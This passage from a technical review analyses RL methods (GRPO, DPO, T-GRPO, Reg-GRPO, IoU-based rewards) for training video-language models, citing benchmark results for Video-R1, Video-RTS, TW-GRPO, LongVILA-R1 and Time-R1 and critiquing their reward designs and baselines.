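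Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) also find, in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, that the two methods push the model in the same direction, but they use the result to argue for DPO. Their models use tools over many steps, so each attempt takes a lot of compute. They sample a few attempts from the current model and train on the best and the worst. If the two updates are this similar, much of GRPO's advantage over ordinary DPO may come from reliable labels and answers sampled from the current model, and DPO can use both.

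### How GRPO amplifies the starting success rate

Mroueh asks where repeated GRPO updates lead. Suppose that each round finds the best possible model for its objective, including the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With rewards of 1 and 0, the model after round $n$ is

$$\pi_n(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)\, \exp\left( \frac{A_{n-1}(o)}{\beta} \right)$$

Here $A_{n-1}(o)$ is the advantage of answer $o$ at the previous round's success rate, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula multiplies the probability of every right answer by one factor and that of every wrong answer by another, smaller one. Dividing the total for right answers by the total for wrong ones gives the odds of success:

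$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\, \exp\left( \frac{1}{\beta \sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1}) + \delta}} \right)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's success rate on the question and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The exponential is always greater than 1, so every round leaves the success rate above the starting model's, and so does any level at which it settles. With $\beta = 2$ and a starting rate of 25 percent, for example, the rate goes to 51 percent and then settles just below 48.

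The result has several conditions:

- Rewards are 0 or 1, and the objective has no clipping.
- The drift penalty is switched on. Recipes that omit it, such as the one in *Reasoning Curriculum*, fall outside the analysis.
- The starting success rate is above 0 and below 1. A model that never answers a question correctly stays at 0.
- The model is flexible enough to reach the optimum in each round.
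- Mroueh proves that the rate settles only if it starts close enough to a stable level. Otherwise it may oscillate.

The formula predicts the direction of change better than its size. With $\beta = 0.1$, each round multiplies the starting odds by at least 485 million, which would make success nearly certain on any question the model ever gets right. Mroueh trained a small text model with that setting on school mathematics, and its average success rate on test questions rose from 21 to 37.5 percent. The model had not trained on those questions, and real updates go only part of the way to the optimum. Where the starting rate was zero, the rate hardly changed, as the analysis predicts.

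Wu and colleagues' results also look like amplification. GRPO with groups of 16 raised a 7B model's average accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.2 to 75.9 percent, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 86.0 to 88.2 percent. Training mostly made the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. On the harder AIME 2025 test, the share solved at least once rose more, from 25.2 to 34.2 percent.

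For video, it matters that all right answers to a question get the same factor. Suppose 60 percent of a model's right answers to a question are lucky guesses and 40 percent come from watching the clip. At the optimum for that question, the proportions are still 60 and 40. Any preference for watching has to come from the combined effect of updates across many questions.

### Groups in which every answer scores the same

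When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the training signal disappears, which researchers call vanishing advantage. For a success rate $p$ and a group of $G$ answers, the chance of this is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight answers, it is under 1 percent at a success rate of 50 percent, 43 percent at 10 or 90 percent, and 92 percent at 1 or 99 percent, so the problem grows as training pushes the success rate toward 100 percent.

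*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a possible case of groups with zero advantage. The model learned nothing from GRPO on 30 prompts and began to learn only when the set was enlarged to 1,000. Each of the 30 prompts came up about 80 times, so the model's answers to many of them may have become uniform. The paper offers this as an explanation but does not report how many groups had zero advantage.

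DAPO excludes from the update any group whose answers all receive the same reward, but only after the model has used computation to generate them. Tang and colleagues describe a method that gives more weight to difficult questions, but it can't help with these groups because their training signal is zero, whatever the weight. They also describe giving partial credit for near misses, which breaks some ties.

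Park, Na and colleagues (2025), in *DeepVideo-R1*, change both the loss and the data. Their loss, Reg-GRPO, turns the update into a regression, in which the model's own changes in probability should match the advantages:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{mean}_i \left( A_i - \hat{A}_i \right)^2, \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)}, \qquad s_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

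Subtracting the group mean cancels a term that depends only on the prompt, as also happens in DPO's derivation. Like the DPO loss, this loss depends only on relative changes in the answers' probabilities, so it would stay the same if all eight answers became less likely by the same factor. A separate drift penalty limits such changes.

The regression removes the need for clipping, which Park and colleagues say can suppress useful gradients. It doesn't help when all the answers in a group get the same score, so the method also adjusts the difficulty of the questions. It compares a question's average reward with the average over the 100 most recent samples. If the question is harder than average, the method shows the model the true answer, has it write several chains of reasoning, and adds part of the best one to the prompt as a hint. If the question is easier, the method adds noise to the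 video frames. The further the question's reward is from the average, the stronger the hint or noise.

Park and colleagues tested this on SEED-Bench-R1, where the task is to identify what a person in a first-person video should do next. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with eight answers per group.

| Training | Familiar tasks and settings | New settings | New tasks and settings |
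|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 32.7 | 27.0 |
| DPO, answers from a fixed model | 35.8 | 35.2 | 30.8 |
| DPO, answers from the current model | 37.1 | 38.1 | 31.9 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 41.0 | 35.4 |
| GRPO with adjusted difficulty | 41.7 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| Reg-GRPO | 44.2 | 44.2 | 39.5 |
| Reg-GRPO with adjusted difficulty | 48.1 | 51.1 | 44.0 |

Fresh answers improved DPO by 1 to 3 points, as the analysis predicts, but left it 2.5 to 3.5 points behind GRPO. Adjusting the difficulty lowered the share of groups with vanishing advantage, but it added only 1 to 2 points to GRPO, compared with 4 to 7 for Reg-GRPO. With Reg-GRPO, hints and noise each helped alone, and using both worked best. Scaling their strength to the question's difficulty scored 1.0 to 2.5 points higher than keeping it fixed.

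These figures come from single runs without error bars, and the paper gives two values, 39.5 and 36.3, for Reg-GRPO alone in the last column. The implementation notes indicate that the GRPO baseline ran without clipping. If so, the regression's gain can't come from removing clipping. On the 7B model, the full method's lead over GRPO shrank from 8–10 points to 3–6.

Adding noise to the frames could also teach the model to rely on a question's wording. If the wording gives the answer away, noise doesn't make the question any harder. When some answers rely on the frames and others on the wording, noise makes the frame-based answers fail more often, so the update favours the wording-based ones. The ablations don't separate questions whose wording gives the answer away from those whose answer is easy to see in the frames.

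### What guessing does to a group

Suppose a model ignores the video and guesses at random among four options, eight times. The chance that at least one guess is right is $1 - 0.75^8$, or about 90 percent, and the chance that all eight are right is negligible. About nine in ten groups of eight therefore produce an update, even though none of the answers depends on the video. In 27 percent of groups, exactly one guess is right, and that guess gets an advantage of +2.65.

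Most of this cancels out over many questions. If each letter is right equally often and the success rate is 25 percent, the answer "B" earns +1.73 on a quarter of the questions and -0.58 on the rest, which averages to zero. The same holds for any habit of reasoning that is unrelated to the right answer. Luck makes the updates noisier without giving them a consistent direction. The exception is a model that trains on the same questions repeatedly, because it can memorize the right letter for each question.

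Lucky guesses don't stop a model from learning to watch, either. Suppose it watches the clip for a fifth of its answers and always gets those right, then guesses the rest with a one-in-four chance of being right. Its success rate is 40 percent, and half of its right answers are luck. The average advantage is still +1.22 for watching and -0.31 for guessing.

Cues in the wording are different because they favour the same kind of answer on many questions. Suppose the longest of four options is right 40 percent of the time and each of the others 20 percent. A model that guesses at random succeeds 25 percent of the time, but choosing the longest option has an average advantage of +0.35, and choosing any other has -0.12. If the model chooses the longest option once on each of 100 questions, the push towards that option adds up to about 35, with a random variation of about 11. Over 10,000 questions,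 the push is about 3,500 and the variation about 113. A weak cue in the training data can therefore produce a strong habit. Tests without the video can reveal whether the data contain such a cue.

Vanishing advantage can then keep the model from unlearning the habit. Once the model always picks the longest option, all eight answers to a question agree, so they are all right or all wrong. The 60 percent of questions on which the habit fails then contribute no correction apart from the drift penalty.

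Training on preference pairs can also teach a model to follow the same cue if the preferred answers follow it more often than the rejected ones. Pairs made by altering the video offer some protection. The question stays the same, so a model that relies only on its wording would tend to give the same answer for both versions of the video.

### Predictions that experiments can test

Several of these arguments lead to predictions about video training that could turn out to be wrong.

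1. With the same questions and labels, replacing fixed pairs with fresh ones should close part of the gap between DPO and GRPO. A matched comparison would also have to give both methods the same computing budget.
2. GRPO should help most on questions that the starting model sometimes gets right. Accuracy on a single attempt should rise more than the chance of at least one success in many attempts.
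3. If wording cues drive learning, accuracy without the video should rise during training along with accuracy with it. Removing text-only answerable questions from the training set should shrink the first gain more than the second.
4. If luck only adds noise, training on stored answers shuffled at random across questions should not improve accuracy on new ones. A gain would suggest that the training had changed something else, such as how reliably the model follows the answer format.

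## Training runs that reward correct multiple-choice answers

Park and colleagues trained on SEED-Bench-R1, which has only one kind of question. Video-R1 was trained on a much broader mix, and several later projects compare their results with Video-R1's.

### The data and rules behind Video-R1

Feng and colleagues found few video questions that call for reasoning, so more than half of their 260,000 training items are about still images. These image items are meant to teach reasoning in general and cover mathematics (37,000), expert and everyday knowledge (37,000), charts (21,000), spatial puzzles (20,000), reading text in pictures (16,000) and general questions (15,000). The remaining items, about 116,000, use video and are meant to teach how events unfold.

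Each type of answer has its own rule for the reward:

- For multiple choice, the option must match the stored one.
- For a numerical question, the number must match exactly.
- For text in a picture, the reward depends on the word error rate, the number of word changes that would turn the output into the stored text, divided by that text's length.
- For a free-form answer, it is the average of three ROUGE scores, which measure shared words, shared word pairs and the longest shared sequence of words.
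- For an estimate such as a distance, it is one minus the relative error. If the true value is 4 metres, an answer of 5 earns 0.75.

Most of the items are multiple-choice or numerical, and the rule is unlikely to misgrade those. ROUGE is much less reliable. If the stored answer is "the man opens the door", the wrong answer "the man closes the door" shares four of five words and two of four word pairs, and receives a reward of 0.7.

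Training started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and had two stages, SFT and then reinforcement learning. A 72-billion-parameter model of the same family wrote reasoning traces for the items, and simple filters left 165,000 of them for SFT. SFT took about 40 hours on up to eight GPUs. Reinforcement learning ran for 1,000 steps, or about 15 hours. According to Wang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) in *VIDEO-RTS*, those steps used about 4,000 items, less than 2 percent of the full set.

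A correct answer also earns an extra 0.2 if the response is between 320 and 512 tokens long. Without this reward, responses became shorter during training and average accuracy was lower. Feng and colleagues point to "aha moments", in which the model goes back over its reasoning, but they explicitly prompt it to use expressions such as "wait" and "Hmm" and encourage it to check itself. The length reward and the prompt therefore partly explain the length and style of the reasoning.

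### What each part of the recipe contributed

With 64 frames, Video-R1 scored 37.1 percent on VSI-Bench and 61.4 percent on Video-MME. The base model, told to reason before answering, scored 31.4 and 59.6 percent. The average gain across all six benchmarks was 3.2 points. GPT-4o scores 34.0 percent on VSI-Bench. The table gives percentages at 16 frames, including those for three versions that each leave out one part of the recipe.

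| Version | VSI-Bench | VideoMMMU | MMVU | MVBench | TempCompass | Video-MME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, reasoning first | 27.7 | 47.8 | 59.2 | 57.4 | 72.2 | 53.1 | 52.9 |
| SFT only | 31.8 | 47.4 | 61.3 | 59.4 | 69.2 | 52.8 | 53.7 |
| Full Video-R1 | 34.6 | 49.8 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 72.6 | 57.4 | 56.9 |
| Without image data | 32.3 | 45.8 | 60.6 | 60.9 | 69.8 | 53.8 | 53.9 |
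| Without the frame-order bonus | 32.7 | 48.3 | 62.1 | 61.1 | 71.3 | 54.5 | 55.0 |
| Without SFT | 31.8 | 49.5 | 63.8 | 60.4 | 70.9 | 53.8 | 55.0 |

SFT alone added less than a point on average, and reinforcement learning added about three more. Leaving the images out of training lowered scores the most. Even on TempCompass, which tests understanding of change over time, the score fell by 2.8 points, twice as much as when the bonus designed to teach temporal reasoning was left out. Much of what Video-R1 learned may therefore be a general habit of working through questions.

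Training for 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 raised the six-benchmark average at 64 frames only slightly, from 58.8 to 59.3 percent, and lowered the VideoMMMU score by a point.

### The bonus for frame order

Plain GRPO gives a model no particular reason to follow events over time if a single frame is enough to answer. Feng and colleagues therefore changed the reward for video questions, in a method they call T-GRPO. The model answers each question eight times with the frames in order and four times with the frames shuffled. Let $p$ be the share of correct answers in the ordered group and $\tilde{p}$ the share in the shuffled group. The reward of an ordered answer $o_i$ becomes

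$$R_i = \begin{cases} r_i + 0.3 & \text{if } o_i \text{ is correct and } p \ge \tilde{p} \\ r_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r_i$ is the usual reward for correctness and format. The idea is that a model that relies on the order of events should do worse when the frames are shuffled, and only then get the bonus.

The formula grants the bonus whenever the ordered group does at least as well as the other group, although Feng and colleagues describe it as requiring the ordered group to do better. If a question's wording gives the answer away, all twelve answers may be correct, and the ordered ones earn the bonus even though the frames played no part. A model can also earn the bonus by chance: with groups of eight and four, one that gets half its answers right whatever the order of the frames would earn it 58 percent of the time.

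The normalization in GRPO creates a bigger problem. Suppose every wrong answer in a group earns $a$ and every right answer earns $b$. The mean is $a + p(b-a)$ and the standard deviation is $(b-a)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the advantage of a right answer is

$$\frac{b - a - p(b-a)}{(b-a)\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

Both $a$ and $b$ cancel, so the advantage is the same as for rewards of 1 and 0. Raising $b$ from 1 to 1.3 therefore has no effect on the advantage.

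The bonus has an effect only if the group contains at least three different rewards, for example when some answers break the format or some correct ones earn the length reward. Suppose a group has four wrong answers and four right ones, two of which are in the rewarded range of lengths. Without the bonus, the rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 1, 1 and four zeros, and the advantages are +1.17 for the right answers of the preferred length, +0.81 for the other right answers and -0.99 for the wrong ones. With the bonus, the advantages are +1.14, +0.85 and -0.99. Here the bonus only weakens the length reward slightly. Since every correct answer in the group receives it, it can't favour a correct answer based on the order of events over a lucky guess.

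Lengths vary in practice, so the bonus probably changed many updates. The version with the bonus scored 1.3 to 2.9 points higher on every benchmark. This is some evidence that the bonus helps, but it comes from comparing one training run with another, and the formula gives little reason to attribute the difference to better use of frame order.

Feng and colleagues offer a more direct measure. They used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to pick out the benchmark questions that require temporal reasoning and to judge whether each response contained any. It found temporal reasoning in 60.2 percent of responses from the version trained without the bonus and 75.0 percent from the version trained with it. However, the criterion was lenient. A response passed if it engaged with "any aspect of the video's temporal structure", such as by mentioning duration, speed or what comes before and after, so it could pass even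 if it got the order of events wrong. The result shows that the model trained with the bonus writes about time more often, but not that it uses the order of the frames.

### Video-RTS: 6,000 questions and no supervised stage

Wang and colleagues tested how much of this recipe is necessary. For Video-RTS, they trained the same base model by GRPO alone, rewarding correctness and format. They started from 12,000 multiple-choice questions about long videos, had a model answer each one eight times, and discarded those it always or never answered correctly. Training on 6,000 of the remaining questions took about half a day on eight GPUs.

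At 32 frames, the trained model scored 64.0 percent on MMVU and 59.0 percent on Video-MME, while Video-R1 scored 63.8 and 59.3. Training on 6,000 stored answers therefore worked about as well as training on 165,000 reasoning traces and then a further 4,000 questions.

Accuracy rose steeply over the first 2,000 training questions and more slowly up to 6,000. After that, adding questions raised accuracy little or even lowered it. Wang and colleagues argue that the base model can already reason and that training mainly teaches it to apply this ability to video questions. The early leveling off also fits the analysis of GRPO as amplifying answers that the model can already give. Learning the answer format could produce the same curve, and training on shuffled answers would help distinguish between these explanations.

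The published scores for Video-RTS are higher than these because they include a test-time procedure. The model answers five times from 32 frames. If all five answers agree, that answer is final. Otherwise the model tries again with twice as many frames, up to a limit of 64 or 128, where the majority answer is used. The percentages below separate the effect of training from that of the test-time procedure.

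| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reasoning first | MMVU | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|
| No training, one answer | 60.0 | 56.6 |
| GRPO training, one answer | 64.0 | 59.0 |
| No training, voting with added frames | 63.8 | 59.6 |
| GRPO training, voting with added frames | 66.4 | 63.0 |

Voting with added frames improved the untrained model as much as training did, and the two gains are largely additive. With both, Video-RTS also reached 40.7 percent on Video-Holmes, a test built on short suspense films, 52.7 percent on VideoMMMU and 56.6 percent on LongVideoBench. Its average lead over Video-R1 on the five benchmarks is 2.4 points. Wang and colleagues stress that it uses fewer frames, an average of 51 against 64, but it also writes at least five answers per question, while Video-R1 writes one. Most of the lead comes from this extra computation at test time.

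### TW-GRPO: several correct options and partial credit

A reward of 0 or 1 gives a nearly right answer the same score as a completely wrong one. *Reinforcing Video Reasoning with Focused Thinking* (Dang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses questions with more than one correct option so that it can give partial credit. If $G$ is the set of correct options and $P$ is the set the model picks, the reward is $|P|/|G|$ when every pick is correct and 0 when any pick is wrong. For example, if B and D are correct, picking only B earns 0.5, and picking B and C earns 0.

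This rule encourages caution. Suppose the model is certain that B is correct and gives D a probability $q$ of also being correct. Picking both earns $q$ on average. Picking B alone earns 0.5 if D is correct and 1 if it isn't, or $1 - q/2$ on average. Adding D raises the average reward only if $q$ is above two-thirds, compared with one-half under an all-or-nothing reward.

Few datasets have such questions, so Dang and colleagues also make them by negation. "Why did the boy pick up the present?" becomes "Why didn't the boy pick up the present?", and the options that were wrong become correct. They remove some of the correct options at random so that the model can't learn to choose several answers whenever a question contains "didn't". On the counterfactual questions of CLEVRER, which uses computer-generated clips of colliding objects, training on converted questions instead of the originals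 raised accuracy from 30.7 to 36.7 percent for one dataset and left it at about 29 percent for another.

Their method, TW-GRPO, also gives tokens different weights in the update. For each position $t$, it computes

$$D_t = \sum_{i=1}^{G} D_{\text{KL}}\left( p_{i,t} \,\|\, \bar{p}_t \right)$$

where $G$ is now the number of answers in the group, $p_{i,t}$ is the model's probability distribution over tokens at position $t$ of answer $i$, and $\bar{p}_t$ is the average of these distributions. Positions where the answers diverge get more weight, and stock openings that every answer shares get less. The comparison goes by position alone, so two answers that make the same points in a different order can also seem to diverge.

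The main run used 1,000 CLEVRER questions, 500 steps and two GPUs. Accuracy on CLEVRER's counterfactual questions reached 50.4 percent, against 41.1 for ordinary GRPO on the same data and 31.6 for Video-R1, which had no comparable training on such questions. Partial credit alone added 0.1 points to ordinary GRPO and token weights alone added 1.5, but together they added 9.3. Confirming an interaction that large requires repeated runs. With token weights in place, partial credit raised accuracy from 26.0 to 42.5 percent on questions with several correct options, but lowered it from 64.9 to 60.9 percent on questions with only one.

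On benchmarks other than CLEVRER, the scores were 65.8 percent on MMVU, 73.3 on TempCompass, 63.3 on MVBench and 55.1 on Video-MME, all at 16 frames. Ordinary GRPO scored slightly higher on Video-MME, at 55.9.

### LongVILA-R1: reinforcement learning on long videos

All three of these systems trained on 16 to 32 frames. *Scaling RL to Long Videos* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced LongVILA-R1, which was built to train on hundreds. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because each training step needs 8 to 16 answers about the same video. LongVILA-R1's software splits the frames among several GPUs, encodes them once and reuses the result for every answer. This made training steps up to 2.1 times as fast at 512 frames. It also let one machine with eight GPUs train on an hour of video at one frame per second.

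Suitable questions were also scarce. Huang and colleagues cut about 18,000 long videos into ten-second clips and had a vision model caption each clip. DeepSeek-R1, which can't process video, then wrote questions, reasoning and answers from the captions. This produced 104,000 items and took about 80,000 GPU hours, several hundred times what Video-RTS used for its entire training run. The researchers had LongVILA answer each question ten times and dropped those it always got right or always got wrong. SFT used 36,000 items, and reinforcement learning used the other 68,000 plus 102,000 from existing datasets.

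With 512 frames, LongVILA-R1-7B scored 65.1 percent on Video-MME, compared with 60.1 for LongVILA-7B, the model it started from. On the group's own test of 1,000 long-video questions, its score rose from 62.7 to 72.0 percent, above Video-R1 (68.1) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (69.3).

Two results cast some doubt on the claim that it learned to reason over long videos. Its Video-MME score rose by 7.8 points on short videos, 4.9 on medium ones and only 2.2 on long ones. One of its largest gains on other benchmarks, from 58.1 to 68.9 percent, was on PerceptionTest, which also supplied some of the additional training questions. Its score on LongVideoBench, which supplied none of them, rose by 0.9 points.

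The reward's contribution is clearer in a smaller version with 1.5 billion parameters. On the group's own test, its score rose from 58.1 to 60.2 percent with SFT, and to 61.9 percent when reinforcement learning followed. More than half of the gain came from SFT, which taught the model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The trained model also made better use of extra frames. Its lead over the original grew from 0.2 points at the smallest number of frames tested to 4.1 points at 512.

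### Whether to imitate reasoning first

These projects' results differ on whether the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage helps. Feng and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both found that skipping it lowered accuracy. *VIDEO-RTS* reports equal results without it, while *VidBridge-R1* (2025) reports clearly better results without it on general understanding, reasoning and captioning. In one of that paper's examples, the model trained with SFT said a black screen lasted an hour in a video of under three minutes. The paper suggests that training a model to imitate reasoning beyond its abilities makes the model worse. *VideoAuto-R1* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) also reports that SFT on Video-R1's traces lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL.

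Part of the disagreement may come from the starting model. Wang and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5-VL has already had enough training in reasoning about images to skip the supervised stage, which may not be true of LongVILA. The starting model can't explain Feng and colleagues' result, since they also used Qwen2.5-VL. But their version without SFT also missed 40 of the 55 hours of training, so the comparison doesn't establish that the traces were worth the time. For Qwen2.5-VL, the evidence leans towards skipping the supervised stage.

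### How much the gains depend on the baseline

In Feng and colleagues' baseline, the untrained model had to reason before answering. This is a natural choice, since Video-R1 reasons first too. But Qwen2.5-VL usually does better on video questions when it answers directly. Dang and colleagues list both scores at 16 frames, in percent:

| Model | NExT-GQA | MMVU | MVBench | TempCompass | Video-MME | Average |
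|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reasoning first | 73.4 | 63.0 | 57.4 | 72.2 | 53.1 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct answer | 75.9 | 65.4 | 63.3 | 72.5 | 56.5 | 66.7 |
| Video-R1 | 74.3 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 72.6 | 57.4 | 66.2 |
| TW-GRPO | 76.1 | 65.8 | 63.3 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 66.7 |

On Video-MME, Video-R1 scores 4.3 points above the first row and 0.9 above the second. Averaged over the five benchmarks, TW-GRPO scores 2.9 points higher than the base model does when it reasons before answering, but no higher than the base model does when it answers directly. TW-GRPO still improves by a large margin in both comparisons on CLEVRER, the source of its training questions.

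Zhong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Videos*, found a similar pattern on nine benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL averaged 49.7 percent when it answered directly and 45.2 percent when told to reason briefly first. Video-R1 averaged 50.9 percent. Most of the apparent gain from training therefore recovers accuracy that Qwen2.5-VL lost when told to reason. Compared with Qwen2.5-VL answering directly, Video-R1 scored 1.2 points higher on average, but results on individual benchmarks ranged from a gain of 4.7 points to a loss of 4.9, and it took about 25 times as long to answer.

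*When Thinking Drifts* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) argues that reasoning can lower accuracy because a model relies increasingly on its own text as a trace grows, so a detail it makes up early shapes everything that follows. If each step had a 2 percent chance of introducing an error, and nothing corrected it, a 20-step trace would be free of errors only two-thirds of the time. The paper's comparison of 20 kinds of question supports part of this account. Reasoning before answering lowered accuracy on quick perceptual judgments, such as whether the scene changes, and raised it on tasks such as counting movements. A majority vote over 20 traces also recovered much of the lost accuracy, which suggests that many of the errors are random and helps explain why voting works so well in Video-RTS.

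Both baselines are legitimate. Comparing a trained model with the reasoning-first score shows how training changed a model that has to reason before it answers. For anyone choosing between models, the direct score is the more relevant comparison. A paper that reports only the reasoning-first score can make a trained model look like a clear advance when it is barely better than the model it started from.

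The number of frames matters just as much. When Liu and colleagues gave each model up to 256 frames, the base model answered 66.0 percent of Video-MME questions correctly without reasoning, which is higher than the published scores of all four trained systems. Under the same conditions, Video-R1 scored 64.3 percent with reasoning and 64.6 percent without, and it also scored slightly below the base model on MMVU, VideoMMMU and LongVideoBench. Training on 16 frames may have left it poorly prepared for 256. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the four systems on questions that can't be answered without the video, and only TW-GRPO and Video-RTS beat Qwen2.5-VL.

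Liu and colleagues found that reasoning consistently helped only on VideoMMMU, mostly on questions about mathematics or physics. Their system, VideoAuto-R1, answers, reasons, and then answers again, and training rewards both answers. At test time, it stops after the first answer if the model assigns that answer a high enough probability. It reasoned on 25 percent of MVBench questions and 51 percent of VideoMMMU questions, and its average response shrank from 149 tokens to 44.

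## Training runs that reward overlap with the right time span

Rewards for temporal grounding can give partial credit based on how much the predicted time span overlaps the correct one, whereas a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong. TPO also uses video segments, but only to make preference pairs of text answers.

### Why imitation suits timestamps badly

*Time-R1* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of SFT with an event labelled as starting at 2 seconds and ending at 4. A prediction of 1.9 to 3.9 seconds is very good, but the SFT loss depends only on the probability of the label's own tokens. A model that expects "1" as the first digit has a high loss, just as high as if it expected "7", even though 1.9 is closer to 2 than 7 is.

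Temporal IoU measures closeness directly. For a predicted span from $s$ to $e$ and a true span from $s^*$ to $e^*$, it is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|[s,e] \cap [s^*,e^*]|}{|[s,e] \cup [s^*,e^*]|}$$

where the bars stand for length in seconds. The spans 1.9 to 3.9 and 2 to 4 share 1.9 seconds and together cover 2.1, so the IoU is 0.90. A prediction of 2 to 9 seconds copies the first number exactly but has an IoU of only 0.29. Using IoU as the reward also makes ties less common. Eight multiple-choice answers can have only two scores for correctness, while eight overlapping spans will often have eight.

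### Time-R1 and its stricter reward

Plain IoU can still be generous. Suppose an event fills a whole 30-second video and the model answers 10 to 25 seconds. Both ends are wrong, yet the IoU is 15/30, or 0.5. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply IoU by one factor for each end:

$$\text{tIoU} = \text{IoU} \cdot \left(1 - \frac{|s - s^*|}{T}\right) \cdot \left(1 - \frac{|e - e^*|}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ is the length of the video. In the example, the start is off by a third of the video and the end by a sixth, so tIoU is $0.5 \times 2/3 \times 5/6 \approx 0.28$. Because $T$ is the length of the video and not of the event, the correction fades in longer videos. With the same event and the same prediction in a five-minute video, tIoU would be 0.48.

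Time-R1 also earns 1 point for writing its reasoning and answer in the required format. Wang and colleagues started from 339,000 labelled examples in existing datasets and had the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, predict a span for each. They then drew 2,500 examples, favouring those where the base model's IoU was around 0.3. They think easy examples lead to overfitting and examples with no overlap rarely produce a reward to learn from. They trained on the set for five passes, and after each pass they dropped any examples where the model's IoU had risen above 0.7. The run took 15 hours on eight GPUs.

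Time-R1 reached an R1@0.7 of 35.3 percent on Charades-STA without training on that dataset. VideoChat-Flash, the best supervised model listed under the same condition, reached 27.6 percent. After further training on Charades-STA, Time-R1 scored 50.1 percent, against 43.0 percent for TimeSuite, a supervised model also tuned on that dataset. These models differ in much more than their training signal, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning itself.

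A better test compares reinforcement learning and SFT using the same base model and the same 2,500 examples. Reinforcement learning raised mean IoU from 16.3 to 29.2 percent. SFT with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, raised it to 25.9 percent, while SFT of the whole language model lowered it to 15.4 percent. The paper's text lists these figures under ActivityNet, but 29.2 matches the reinforcement learning model's score on TVGBench, the group's own test of 800 queries. That model's ActivityNet score is 40.5. On Video-MME, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 53.0 to 54.2 percent, and SFT with LoRA lowered it to 51.7 percent.

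The lead over SFT is either 14 points or 3, depending on the version of SFT. Full SFT used a learning rate 20 times that of reinforcement learning, so it may have failed because it changed the model too much. The smaller lead seems the fairer estimate of what the reward adds, though even that comparison matches the data but not the training time.

The stricter reward, tIoU, helped only when combined with other parts of the recipe. In a single pass over the data, replacing IoU with tIoU lowered R1@0.7 on TVGBench from 13.2 to 12.9 percent. Over several passes, the same change raised it from 14.2 to 16.4 percent. By the fifth pass, test performance had begun to fall with IoU but was still rising with tIoU. Selecting examples by difficulty instead of at random raised mean IoU from 27.4 to 28.6 percent but lowered R1@0.7 slightly.

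VideoChat-R1, another early system, was trained on several perception tasks at once. *VideoTemp-o3* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-tested it and reported a mean IoU of 54.9 percent on Charades-STA, compared with 38.5 percent for Qwen2.5-VL. On ActivityNet, VideoChat-R1 scored 36.8 percent and Qwen2.5-VL scored 26.8 percent. Both early systems therefore looked like large advances on the standard tests.

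### Wide spans and arbitrary guesses

Partial credit can also reward vague answers. Suppose a 10-second event can start anywhere in a one-minute video, and the model cannot predict where. A random 10-second guess gets an average IoU of about 0.15, while answering with the whole minute gets 10/60, or 0.17. Training on plain IoU would push such a model towards answering with the whole video. Time-R1's two extra factors reverse this order. The random guess gets an average tIoU of about 0.13, and the whole minute gets 0.05.

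Liu and colleagues train their model, VideoTemp-o3, with a penalty for low-quality spans. The model first skims a long video and selects a segment. It then receives that segment at a higher frame rate and either answers or picks a better segment. Training rewards the right answer, the right format and the segment's overlap with a reference span, measured as intersection over union (IoU). They argue that plain IoU encourages arbitrary choices of span, so they subtract 0.1 from the reward whenever IoU is below 0.1.

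Without the penalty, a plain IoU reward gave worse results than no overlap reward on both ReXTime and VideoMMMU. On ReXTime, which tests both the answer and the time span that supports it, mean IoU was 29.5 percent with the full reward, including the penalty, 26.2 with no overlap reward and 23.8 with plain IoU. The model had scored 23.7 before reinforcement learning, so training with plain IoU added almost nothing. On VideoMMMU, the scores were 53.2 percent with the full reward, 51.6 with no overlap reward and 44.2 with plain IoU.

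It is less clear whether the model was gaming the reward. If it had learned to exploit plain IoU, its IoU reward should have risen during training. In Liu and colleagues' curves for training without the penalty, the IoU reward stayed flat, the total reward fell, and more answers broke the required format. That looks more like unstable training than a successful exploit. It is also unclear why such a small penalty would matter so much. If all eight predictions in a group have an IoU below 0.1, they all lose the same 0.1, and subtracting the group mean cancels it. The penalty affects only groups with predictions on both sides of the threshold, where it widens the gap between their rewards.

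### Different errors with the same score

IoU is zero for every prediction that doesn't overlap the event, however close it is. If an event runs from second 20 to second 30, predictions of 31 to 41 and 80 to 90 both score zero. When no prediction in a group overlaps the event, the group contributes no advantage. Time-R1's tIoU has the same problem because it multiplies IoU, so it is also zero for these predictions.

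Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TimeLens2*, fill the gap with a second reward based on the Wasserstein distance. The method spreads one unit of weight evenly over the predicted time and another over the true time, and measures how far the weight would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other. If that distance is $W$ and the true time lasts $L$ seconds in total, the reward is

$$R_{\text{TW}} = \exp\left(-\frac{W}{L}\right)$$

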